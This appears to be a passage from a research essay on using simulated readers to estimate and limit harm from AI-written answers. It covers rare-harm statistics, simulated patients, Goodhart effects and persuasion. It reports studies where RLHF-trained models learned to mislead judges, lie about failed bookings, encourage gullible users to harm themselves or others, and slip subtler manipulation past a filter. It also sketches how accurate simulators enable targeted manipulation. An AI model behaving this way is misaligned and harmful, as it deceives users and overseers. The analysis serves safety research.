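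*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The Decoder reports rates of about 1 in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The rates rose over time. Users also gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so a developer cannot rely on complaints to find them. These rates are per conversation, while OpenAI's main figures are per user, and neither set of figures covers what people did afterward.

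The known deaths are not enough to estimate a rate either. Digital Trends summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report of at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations, and notes that this does not show that the chatbot was the cause. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) blames much of the gap in public knowledge on deliberate secrecy by the companies.

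### Hits and misses

Imagine a developer who does have the outcomes of 100,000 readers, ten of whom reacted harmfully, and compares them with a simulator's predictions.

| | Reader was harmed | Reader was not harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicted harm | 4 | 6 |
| Simulator predicted no harm | 6 | 99,984 |

The simulator predicted that ten readers would be harmed, and ten were, so its forecast of the average was exactly right. It was also right about 99.988 percent of individual readers, but it missed six of the ten who were harmed.

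The simulator missed 6 of the 10 harmed readers, and the other 99,990 people don't affect this miss rate. With only ten cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 26 to 88 percent. By the rule of three, showing that a simulator misses fewer than one harmful reaction in ten would take about 30 real cases with no misses. If the reaction occurs once in 10,000 readers, a random sample would need about 300,000 people to include 30 cases.

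Simulated answers also tend to vary less than real ones, and small errors in the spread of reactions cause larger relative errors toward the extremes. Suppose reactions follow a bell curve, and harm begins at a point that one reader in 10,000 passes. A simulator with the right average but 20 percent too little spread would put only one reader in 600,000 past that point, understating the frequency of harm by a factor of 60. The same simulator would place 11 percent of readers more than one standard deviation of the real reactions above the average, where the true share is 16 percent. A developer who checked only that range would not see how large the error is for rare reactions.

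### Simulated patients and clinicians' judgment

Researchers have built many simulated patients, mostly to test chatbots. One language model plays a distressed user, the chatbot under test replies, and clinicians or another model grade the replies. The simulated user is the important part for a reader model, but these studies usually check it less thoroughly than the grading.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) evaluates VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles with different levels of risk and openness, and the researchers simulated 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians graded each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a language model acting as judge reached 0.81 against their consensus. But the four judge models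 tested caught only 77 to 85 percent of the ratings that clinicians marked as high potential for harm.

The simulated users did less well than the judges. The clinicians' rating of a user's suicide risk matched the scripted level 72 percent of the time, and in 53 of the 59 mismatches they saw less risk than the script specified. Their rating of how openly the user disclosed that risk matched the script 36.5 percent of the time, about what chance would give with three levels. Some of the underrating of risk may be realistic, since people who hide their intentions do look less at risk than they are. The mismatch in disclosure is more serious for a safety test, because a chatbot is most likely to misjudge guarded users.

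Another study found higher ratings of realism. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed. These users held 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Across 488 ratings, clinicians gave the exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1 percent clearly artificial. They agreed less about how concerning the chatbots' replies were. The correlation was 0.41 between two clinicians and 0.49 between a clinician and the automated judge, so the clinicians' ratings are a noisy standard for testing the judge.

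The researchers state that their simulated users are not calibrated to real patients, and they describe their results as a floor on the risk. That description fits the range of problems they found better than it fits how often those problems occurred, because they instructed the simulated users to provoke failures, which real users usually don't try to do.

Realism also differs from predictive accuracy. A clinician can recognize that a simulated patient sounds real in a conversation, but cannot tell from it how many real patients would have reacted differently. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) compared its simulated patients with substance use disorders to their own scripted profiles and found strong agreement on all 26 characteristics. Nine practitioners also rated the patients as realistic. Both checks could succeed even if every simulated patient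 reacted to a careless reply in the same way.

Two benchmarks test whole populations of simulated patients. *PSI-Bench* (2026) tested seven language models as patients with depression and found that they varied too little and moved toward positive feelings too quickly. A verifier that relied on such a patient would overestimate how quickly readers recover from a bad answer. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had four models complete 7,200 psychiatric assessments each. The assessments used a standard depression questionnaire without its ninth question, which asks about thoughts of death and self-harm, because that question could trigger the models' safety refusals. The audit therefore left out the answers most relevant to a rare and serious harm.

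*SimAI* (2026) builds its simulated patients from published case reports and warns that they may not capture how varied real psychiatric conditions are, so its safety findings depend on how well the simulator represents real patients. Doctors often publish a case because it is unusual, so case reports can widen the range of simulated patients but cannot show how common each kind of patient is.

### Simulated and real conversations

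Tests on real conversations sometimes give different results from tests with simulated users. In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic reports that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than an older model on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions when another model played the user. When the same three models continued real older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, they corrected course only 10, 16.5 and 37 percent of the time. The tests differ in more than the user, because the second starts from conversations that have already gone wrong, which are harder to turn around. But real users have such conversations, and the simulated test did not reveal how poorly the models handle them.

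In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm, including delusions, from chatbots. They took stretches of up to 20 messages, gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, and scored its reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies whose model was known. Delusion-linked behavior appeared in 86.2 percent of the original replies they scored, and in 50.3 percent of GPT-4o's replies when they ran it again on the same messages.

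Moore and colleagues expected this because they had chosen the conversations for being harmful. Part of what made them harmful was chance, which a rerun is unlikely to reproduce. They add that the rerun lacked the original product's system prompts and memory, so their test may underestimate such behavior in real use. Checking a simulator against known cases of harm raises the same problem, since those cases are a poor guide to how the average vulnerable reader responds.

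They also found that models do worse in long conversations. In one comparison, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. The simulated conversations in the two clinician studies lasted at most 10 turns in one and 20 in the other.

*DelusionEval* tests chatbots using fixed user messages, but its transcripts could also test how well a reader model predicts the user's next response. Even a perfect result would prove little about how often the model misses, because with no misses among 18 people, the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in six.

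*Beyond Simulations* repeated four published simulation-based safety tests and then audited 20,000 real conversations with an AI built for mental health. Clinicians reviewed only the conversations that an automated judge had flagged. They found no case of suicide risk that had gone without crisis resources, but they found three mentions of other self-harm that had not triggered a crisis response. There may have been more failures in the conversations they didn't review. By the rule of three, the rate of missed suicide risk would be below about 1 in 6,700 conversations, but only if the judge flagged every dangerous one.

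### Looking where the cases are

A developer can oversample the people most likely to react badly and then weight the results back to the population. If a share π of users belongs to the high-risk group, the overall rate is

p = π · p₁ + (1 − π) · p₀,

where p₁ is the rate inside the group and p₀ is the rate outside it. Take π as 0.07 percent and suppose that 30 of 3,000 people in the group react harmfully and none of 3,000 people outside it do. The estimate is 1 percent of 0.07 percent, or 7 in a million. A random sample of 6,000 would probably have contained no cases at all.

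The estimate assumes that p₀ is close to zero, but 3,000 results outside the group with no harmful reaction show only that p₀ is below 1 in 1,000. That bound is far larger than the estimate itself. To certify an overall rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer would still need to observe about 300,000 people outside the group or have a strong reason to believe they are safe. Mills Rodrigo cites anecdotal evidence that people with no earlier mental health condition can also develop delusions while using chatbots.

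The weights also have to be known. Before release, OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This selection makes the tests good at showing improvement. On one set, the updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behavior 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent before the update. But converting 92 percent into a rate for ordinary users requires knowing how likely each conversation was to be selected.

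### Case-control data from deployment logs

Epidemiologists study rare diseases by starting with the people who have them. The equivalent here is to collect every known harmful reaction from a service's records, add a random sample of other users, and compare what the two groups read. Suppose a million people read one of two answers about tiredness, and 100 of them stopped taking their tablets and came to harm. Of those 100, 60 had read the version without the line about ringing the pharmacist, compared with 300 of 900 randomly chosen others. The odds ratio is

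(60/40) / (300/600) = 3,

so readers of the version without the line had about three times the risk. The calculation needed the records of 1,000 people instead of a million. It gives only the ratio. To get the risk itself, the developer must also know that there were 100 cases in a million readers, which gives about 1.8 per 10,000 without the line and 0.6 with it.

If the records contain a random half of the cases, the ratio is still right, but both risks come out at half their true size. If people who read the pharmacist line are more likely to report having stopped, the ratio is wrong as well. The ratio can also be misleading if the assistant tends to leave out the line when talking to people who already seem determined to stop.

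Large providers already use conversation logs to forecast how their models will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. It includes forecasts for GPT-5.4 that the researchers made without seeing the outcomes. Logs record the model's behavior completely, but not the reader's. The data also exclude temporary chats and users who do not allow their conversations to be used for improving models. People who suspect they are being watched may well opt out or use temporary chats.

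### Extrapolating from milder reactions

It may be possible to estimate a reaction too rare to observe from more common ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for language models. They estimated the probability that each test query would produce a given bad output, even if it usually did not. The highest of these probabilities rise with the number of queries in a regular way:

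−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, and C and k are constants fitted to the ten highest-scoring queries. For illustration, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 percent chance of producing the bad output and the worst in 1,000 has a 10 percent chance. Then −ln Q halves with each tenfold increase, and the forecast is 32 percent for the worst query in 10,000 and 56 percent for the worst in 100,000.

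The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The method assumes the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and its forecasts are sensitive to which ten queries happen to score highest.

Applying the method to readers runs into a more basic obstacle, which is that a reader's first reading can't be repeated. Jones and colleagues could estimate a small probability for each query because a language model can answer the same query thousands of times from the same starting point. Ben reads the answer once, and a second reading would be a different event. A developer could run the method on a simulated Ben, but the result would be a careful estimate of the probability of a rare harmful reaction in the simulator rather than in Ben.

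With real people, the developer would have to extrapolate from mild reactions to severe ones, which works only if both have the same cause. For example, if 1 reader in 100 skips one dose after an answer and 1 in 1,000 skips two, the developer could forecast that 1 in 10,000 will skip three. But most people who skip a dose have forgotten it, while someone who thinks the tablets are poison has a different reason. Counting forgetful readers doesn't help the developer estimate how many readers think the tablets are poison.

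### Using simulators to find failures

A simulator can help developers find problems even if it is inaccurate about how often they occur. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) describes a project in which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Most models were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. A developer can read those replies and fix the model whether such replies would occur once in a hundred conversations or once in a million.

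Finding no harmful reactions is much weaker evidence than finding some. If a simulator cannot produce the reader who believes the doctor is a poisoner, it will miss that reaction in 50,000 conversations just as it would in 50. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that their framework can miss problems, and that people should interpret its results alongside expert review and monitoring of real use. Real cases can widen the search. A team at the MIT Media Lab built more than 2,000 simulated scenarios from 18 publicly reported cases, though these scenarios cover variations on harms that somebody has already noticed.

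### The limit on exposing people

Collecting the missing data by showing the risky text to enough people could harm some of them. If a text harms 1 reader in 100,000, a study of 300,000 readers would harm three on average, with only a 5 percent chance of harming none. Studying vulnerable readers requires fewer people but concentrates the harm. Checking the 1 percent limit among people with signs of psychosis takes about 300 of them, and if the true rate is at that limit, the study would again harm three on average.

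Weilnhammer and colleagues give this as a reason for simulating. In one of their experiments, they replaced a chatbot's first worrying reply in a conversation with a calmer one and continued both versions. For at least five turns, the chatbot's replies were less concerning in the version with the calmer reply. Repeating this with real patients would mean leaving one group with a reply the researchers already believed to be harmful.

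An experiment can be acceptable if both answers meet the current standard of care and nobody knows which is better, as when a developer adds a line about the pharmacist for half of its users. It should also have a rule for stopping early. Such a study would measure whether the line helps, but it would contain few of the severe cases that a simulator has to get right, because a reviewer would not allow many users to be harmed. The other severe cases come from people harmed in ordinary use, as in the 18 transcripts behind *DelusionEval*, and become available only after the assistant has given the answer.

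## When text is optimized against a simulated reader

Researchers usually test a simulator on texts that people wrote or picked without its help. Developers then use it to influence which texts readers see, for example by sending the draft with the best predicted reaction or by training the assistant to write such drafts. Both methods favor texts that the simulator overrates, so its accuracy on ordinary texts is a poor guide to its accuracy on texts selected or written this way. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

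### The best of 1,000 drafts

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts of the answer about tiredness. The simulator scores how well readers would react to each one, on a scale where the average draft gets 0, and the assistant sends the draft with the highest score. Write the score as

U = V + E,

where V is the draft's true value and E is the simulator's error. Let V and E vary from draft to draft as independent bell curves, each with an average of zero. The best guess of V from U is then a straight line with slope Cov(V, U)/Var(U). Because E is independent of V, Cov(V, U) is just Var(V), so the average true value of drafts with score u is

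u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

If true value and simulator error both have variance 1, each makes up half of any score on average. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve is about 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score is about 4.6, and the draft that received it has a true value of about 2.3. This is still better than a random draft, which has an average value of 0. But the simulator's error also averages about 2.3 on this draft, the only one a reader sees. Subtracting the simulator's average error on ordinary drafts would not help, because that average is zero.

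A developer who knew the two variances could instead halve every score, and the prediction for the winning draft would be right on average. This works only if the errors follow a bell curve even far from the middle, where the developer has almost no data.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider only drafts whose score exceeds a threshold and prove that the effect of raising the threshold depends on the error's tails. If the error is independent of the true value and has light enough tails, the average true value of these drafts keeps rising. If the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much less rare, and the true value does not, the average falls back to that of a random draft, because a very high score then nearly always comes from a huge error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*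 (2024) shows that the result can be even worse when the error's tail follows a power law thicker than the true value's, since higher scores then go with lower true values among the top scorers.

Heavy tails can come from a single blind spot. Suppose that, in the example above, one draft in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the simulator mistakenly add 10 points. The simulator's top-scoring draft then has a true value of about 1.1 when chosen from 10 drafts and about 1.6 when chosen from 100. With 1,000 drafts, the true value drops to about 1.0, because at least one draft has a 63 percent chance of containing the phrase, and such a draft almost always gets the top score. A developer who tested the simulator on 100 ordinary drafts would probably have found nothing wrong.

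Kwa and colleagues also examined two *reward models*, trained to predict which answers people prefer. On answers from an ordinary language model, the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They doubt that the errors of such models are independent of true value. They also note that the catastrophic case cannot occur when the score has fixed limits. A reader model that returns the probability that Ben stops taking his tablets has such limits, so its error cannot exceed 100 percentage points. These limits help little when the specification allows a probability of at most 1 percent and most drafts differ by a fraction of a point, because an error of 25 points is then enormous.

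### A safety filter also selects errors

A verifier that only approves or blocks drafts also favors those the simulator overrates. In the bell-curve example, if half of all drafts pass, the simulator overrates the passing drafts by about 0.6 on average. If only one in 1,000 passes, it overrates them by about 2.4. Tightening the limit therefore improves the answers by less than it improves their scores.

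The effect is stronger when the assistant searches for a draft that will pass. Suppose the reader model blocks 98 percent of the drafts that would lead Ben to stop. One such draft has a 2 percent chance of getting through. If the assistant tries up to 100 rewordings, each with the same independent chance, the chance that one gets through is 87 percent. Even if nobody intends it, an assistant rewarded for answers that Ben likes, and penalized for answers that the verifier blocks, would learn which ways of agreeing with him get past the reader model. This search raises ε, the error rate in the bound of Dalrymple and colleagues, and so weakens the guarantee.

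### How far optimization can go

Measuring this effect with people is expensive because it takes a great many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a smaller model and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true score.

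The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For the method of picking the best of n answers, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the smaller model, and d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the system would ordinarily write. For the best of n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and further search makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000. They also point out that independent bell-curve errors would never produce a fall, so the real errors must have been of a more harmful kind.

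Larger reward models and more training data allowed better true scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the role of data. In their theory, the largest gain grows in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, more search has nothing to gain and risks doing harm. Since K is about ln n − 1 for the best of n answers, the number of drafts worth comparing grows at most in proportion to the data. The benefit grows far more slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 makes √ln M only 40 percent larger. Their experiments, which used a model with 70 billion parameters as the truth, fitted this pattern closely.

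Neither experiment involved people, so the numbers don't apply directly to readers. The dependence on data is still discouraging for the tablet, because each new data point takes a month of following someone at home.

### Optimizing for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the results on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training that rewards answers according to a prediction of what people will approve. A pilot study for their programming task had shown that people judged a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This simulated judge agreed with human judges almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

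After training, people who had ten minutes to judge each program approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, but the share of correct programs barely rose. Their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. The model had learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the tests people would think of. In a reading task, training with two other rewards raised approval by 9.4 and 6.0 points, again with almost no gain in correctness.

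The simulated judge predicted approval well, but problems arose because approval differs from correctness. A developer who optimized the tablet answer for Ben's approval would face the same problem, since Ben may well prefer an answer that agrees the tablet isn't worth it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant that had already been safety-trained. The assistant learned to claim that failed flight bookings had succeeded, because admitting the error brought bad ratings. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

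The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users responsive to such encouragement and gave them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible. The assistant learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly show the change. The experiment is evidence of what training does when such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because the researchers wrote them into the simulation.

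They also tried using a language model as a judge to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the assistant learned subtler manipulation that the judge missed, as one would expect when training optimizes against a filter.

### Training on simulated users and testing on people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy talked to. Language models judged each conversation. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply at each turn.

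| Assistant's training | Score with the prompted simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | People's preference over the original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | 68.5 | 60.9 | n/a |
| Against the prompted simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Against the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training against the prompted simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. A developer who tested the two trained assistants only on the prompted simulator would have thought them equally good. Using a larger model as the prompted simulator brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

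One reason may be that prompted users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real users and found that the simulators inflated assistants' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback. Another reason may be that prompted users are too predictable. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an agent against one language model playing the user at two temperatures. With the nearly deterministic user, the agent's training reward stayed high while its performance on a separate benchmark got worse. With the more random user, its benchmark performance did not decline in this way.

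Gains against a prompted simulator sometimes carry over to real people. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant in conversations with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. In a study with 201 people, the assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent. Part of its reward came from measures that a pleasant simulated user could not inflate, such as whether finished code passed its tests. This may explain why the result differed from that of Suh and colleagues.

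Optimizing text against simulated readers can make it more appealing to real people but also less accurate. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained a model to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Real people also preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, but the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent because the reward did not measure honesty.

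*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) trains assistants against several simulators and has a Gemini model grade them. It doesn't test the assistants on people, so its results leave open how real users would respond.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

A developer can train several simulators and distrust texts on which they disagree, for example by scoring each draft as

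mean score − κ · (standard deviation across simulators),

where κ sets the size of the penalty. This assumes that the simulators make different mistakes. Suppose half of the error variance in the first example comes from mistakes that all the simulators share. Averaging a large number of them removes the other half. The best of 1,000 drafts then scores about 4.0 and is truly worth about 2.6, compared with 4.6 and 2.3 for one simulator.

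Adding more simulators does not remove the shared half, and the penalty does not count it because the simulators agree. Language models trained on much the same text are likely to share a lot. If every simulated Ben looks up official advice before he acts, five of them will all approve the same dangerous answer. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization, though one reports that ensembles did not eliminate it.

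A cheaper check is to test the assistant on a held-out simulator, one not used in training. In an experiment by Suh and colleagues, testing with a fine-tuned simulator revealed a weakness in an assistant trained on a prompted simulator. The check stops working if the held-out simulator is later used in training, and it misses any error that the simulators share.

### Limits on search

The developer can also search less. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four kinds of Goodhart effect, including the simple one in the bell-curve example and cases where a system behaves very differently under strong optimization. It also suggests starting from a trusted distribution, a way of producing texts whose average error is known to be low. A *quantilizer* does this by drawing drafts from the trusted distribution and picking at random among the best-scoring fraction q. No draft becomes more than 1/q times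 as likely as before, so a harm with an average rate of c under the trusted distribution has a rate of at most c/q after selection.

Suppose one ordinary answer in 100,000 leads to a harm that the simulator cannot detect. Picking at random from the top tenth of drafts raises the rate to 1 in 10,000 at worst, whatever the simulator's blind spots are. The answer is less useful, though. In the bell-curve example, a draft from the top tenth has a true value of about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000.

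The bound depends only on the average rate of harm from ordinary answers, which a developer can estimate from a human sample if the harm isn't too rare. But it applies to the average reader, and Ben's risk may be higher. The bound also weakens over a conversation, because choosing each reply from the top tenth could make a particular sequence of ten replies up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

A limit on KL divergence is more common in training. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a system can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to its original behavior, because it only rarely needs to produce a wildly overrated text. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues more broadly that a sufficiently capable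 system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends toward catastrophe, and that limiting its capabilities by the right amount both avoids this and yields valuable results. Choosing that amount for a system optimizing against a reader model would require knowing how quickly the reader model's errors grow under search.

### Fresh human checks and retraining

People's reactions to the selected text are free of the simulator's errors, so a new human sample can reveal that the winning draft is worth 2.3 instead of 4.6. The sample has to be collected after the selection, and it has to measure the outcome in the specification because human judgments can also be wrong. In the study by Wen and colleagues, training the model made its human judges easier to mislead.

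Repeated checks can bring the problem back, because the developer ends up selecting for lucky samples. Suppose a draft passes if none of 300 readers stops taking the tablet, which supports a limit of about 1 percent on the share of readers who stop. A draft that makes 2 percent of readers stop will pass about once in 430 tries, but if the assistant submits 100 such drafts, there is a 21 percent chance that at least one passes. The developer has to fix the number of submissions in advance and make the test strict enough to allow for them.

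The simulator can also be retrained on the reactions collected in these checks. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant's behavior changes during training. They suggest retraining it repeatedly. They also suggest starting simulated conversations from real ones and running them for only a few turns, so that the simulator has less time to drift from how people behave.

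Retraining assumes that people can react to the new texts safely and that the simulator learns more from them than the particular phrases it misjudged. Each round corrects the errors found by the last search, but the next search may find others. The developer will eventually correct them all if there are few, but in open-ended text there may always be more. No human has yet read the answers selected after the latest retraining.

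## Accurate simulators as tools for manipulation

When a developer optimizes text against a simulator, the simulator's errors affect which text is selected. An accurate simulator poses a different danger, because anyone who can predict how a text will affect a reader can search for one that has the effect they want.

Suppose a company that sells herbal remedies wants Ben to give up his tablets. A verifier takes one answer x and checks that K(stopped | s, x) is low for every reader state s. The company would keep s fixed at Ben's state and compare texts:

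x* = argmaxₓ K(stopped | s, x),

which is the text with the highest chance of making him stop. Both calculations use the same K.

Companies and political campaigns already compare messages by showing them to random groups of people, but this is slow. If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 and 1,000 people read each message, the standard error of the difference between two messages is about 1.1 points. Testing 50 messages this way would take 50,000 people and still could not reliably separate messages whose effects differ by one point.

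A simulator needs no participants, which also keeps the search secret, because people in a real test can complain about a cruel message or pass it to a journalist. It can also predict Ben's reaction to each of 50 opening messages as if it were the first he had read, whereas the real Ben would remember the earlier ones.

### Why rough predictions are enough

If predicted and true effects both follow bell curves, picking the best-scoring of n messages instead of a random one gains, on average,

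ρ · σ · mₙ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, ρ is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and mₙ is the average highest value in n draws from a standard bell curve (about 1.6 for 12 draws and 2.5 for 100). With σ at one point and ρ at 0.5, choosing among 100 messages gains about 1.25 points. If the simulator doubles every effect, ρ stays the same and so does the choice, although the error would mislead a verifier.

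GPT-4 was often good at ranking the treatments in 70 US survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants, but it put their effects at around twice the real size. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes these results from a 2026 study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The abstract of the later study, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, reports lower correlations in 15 megastudies, which test many interventions side by side. Comparing many interventions is closer to a persuader's task, and the model did about as well at it as pooled expert forecasters.

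The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could be misused to identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley concludes that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set.

A simulator can rank options correctly for a group without predicting individuals' ratings. In one of the Columbia team's experiments, reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), about 1,200 people rated how much six advertising practices violated their privacy. Their digital twins put the practices in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.88), but the correlation between a person's rating and their own twin's was near zero wherever it could be computed. The twins also rated the practices as much less of a violation. An advertiser who relied on them would choose sensibly among the practices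 but underestimate how many customers each one would annoy.

Simulated people can also respond to persuasion that barely affects real people. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), an experiment on environmental behavior, real participants' self-reported consumption score rose by 0.017, while the scores of two kinds of simulated participants rose by 0.14 and 0.25. The researchers had expected no change in reports of past behavior.

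### Choosing a message by prediction, then measuring people

Few experiments use a simulator's predictions to choose how to influence people and then measure the effect. *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. A language model wrote candidate messages for eight situations, such as an airline representative facing the press after a crash, then played the audiences and compared the messages in pairs. Human raters preferred the winners to messages from simpler methods, and the simulated audiences agreed reasonably well with people in five of the eight situations. But the raters judged how well a message would work on somebody else.

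*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the best test so far. It measured how much UK adults changed their opinions when they discussed political issues with language models that were trying to persuade them. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict the change in a person's belief from the conversation so far, which makes it a reader model. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted change.

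With open models, this raised the average shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points. The smallest model's shift rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating a version of GPT-4o. With the large developers' own models, one experiment found no gain (−0.08 points), another found a gain of 0.80, and the combined estimate was 0.63. The researchers suspect that heavily post-trained models write replies so similar that choosing among them helps little, which would make σ small in the formula.

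This is evidence that selection by a reader model works, but the model had learned from tens of thousands of recorded reactions to the same kind of conversation. The evidence is weaker for simulators that have not seen such data. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trained a fundraising chatbot against simulated people and left tests with real users to future work.

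### How well AI persuades without a simulator

Language models can already persuade people, and a reader model adds to that ability. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (a standardized difference of 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09), but later, larger experiments with newer models found that AI was more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations in which people talked to an AI or a human without being told which. The table shows how much more the AI shifted opinions than each group of human persuaders did.

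| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

The AI had instructions to supply information but no simulated reader. Its advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

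The researchers also measured behavior by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Among people surveyed again a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Fading is less reassuring when someone stops taking a tablet, because a week without it can do damage that a later change of mind does not undo. A £1 donation is also weak evidence of how easily someone can talk Ben out of a medicine.

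### Whether personal data helps

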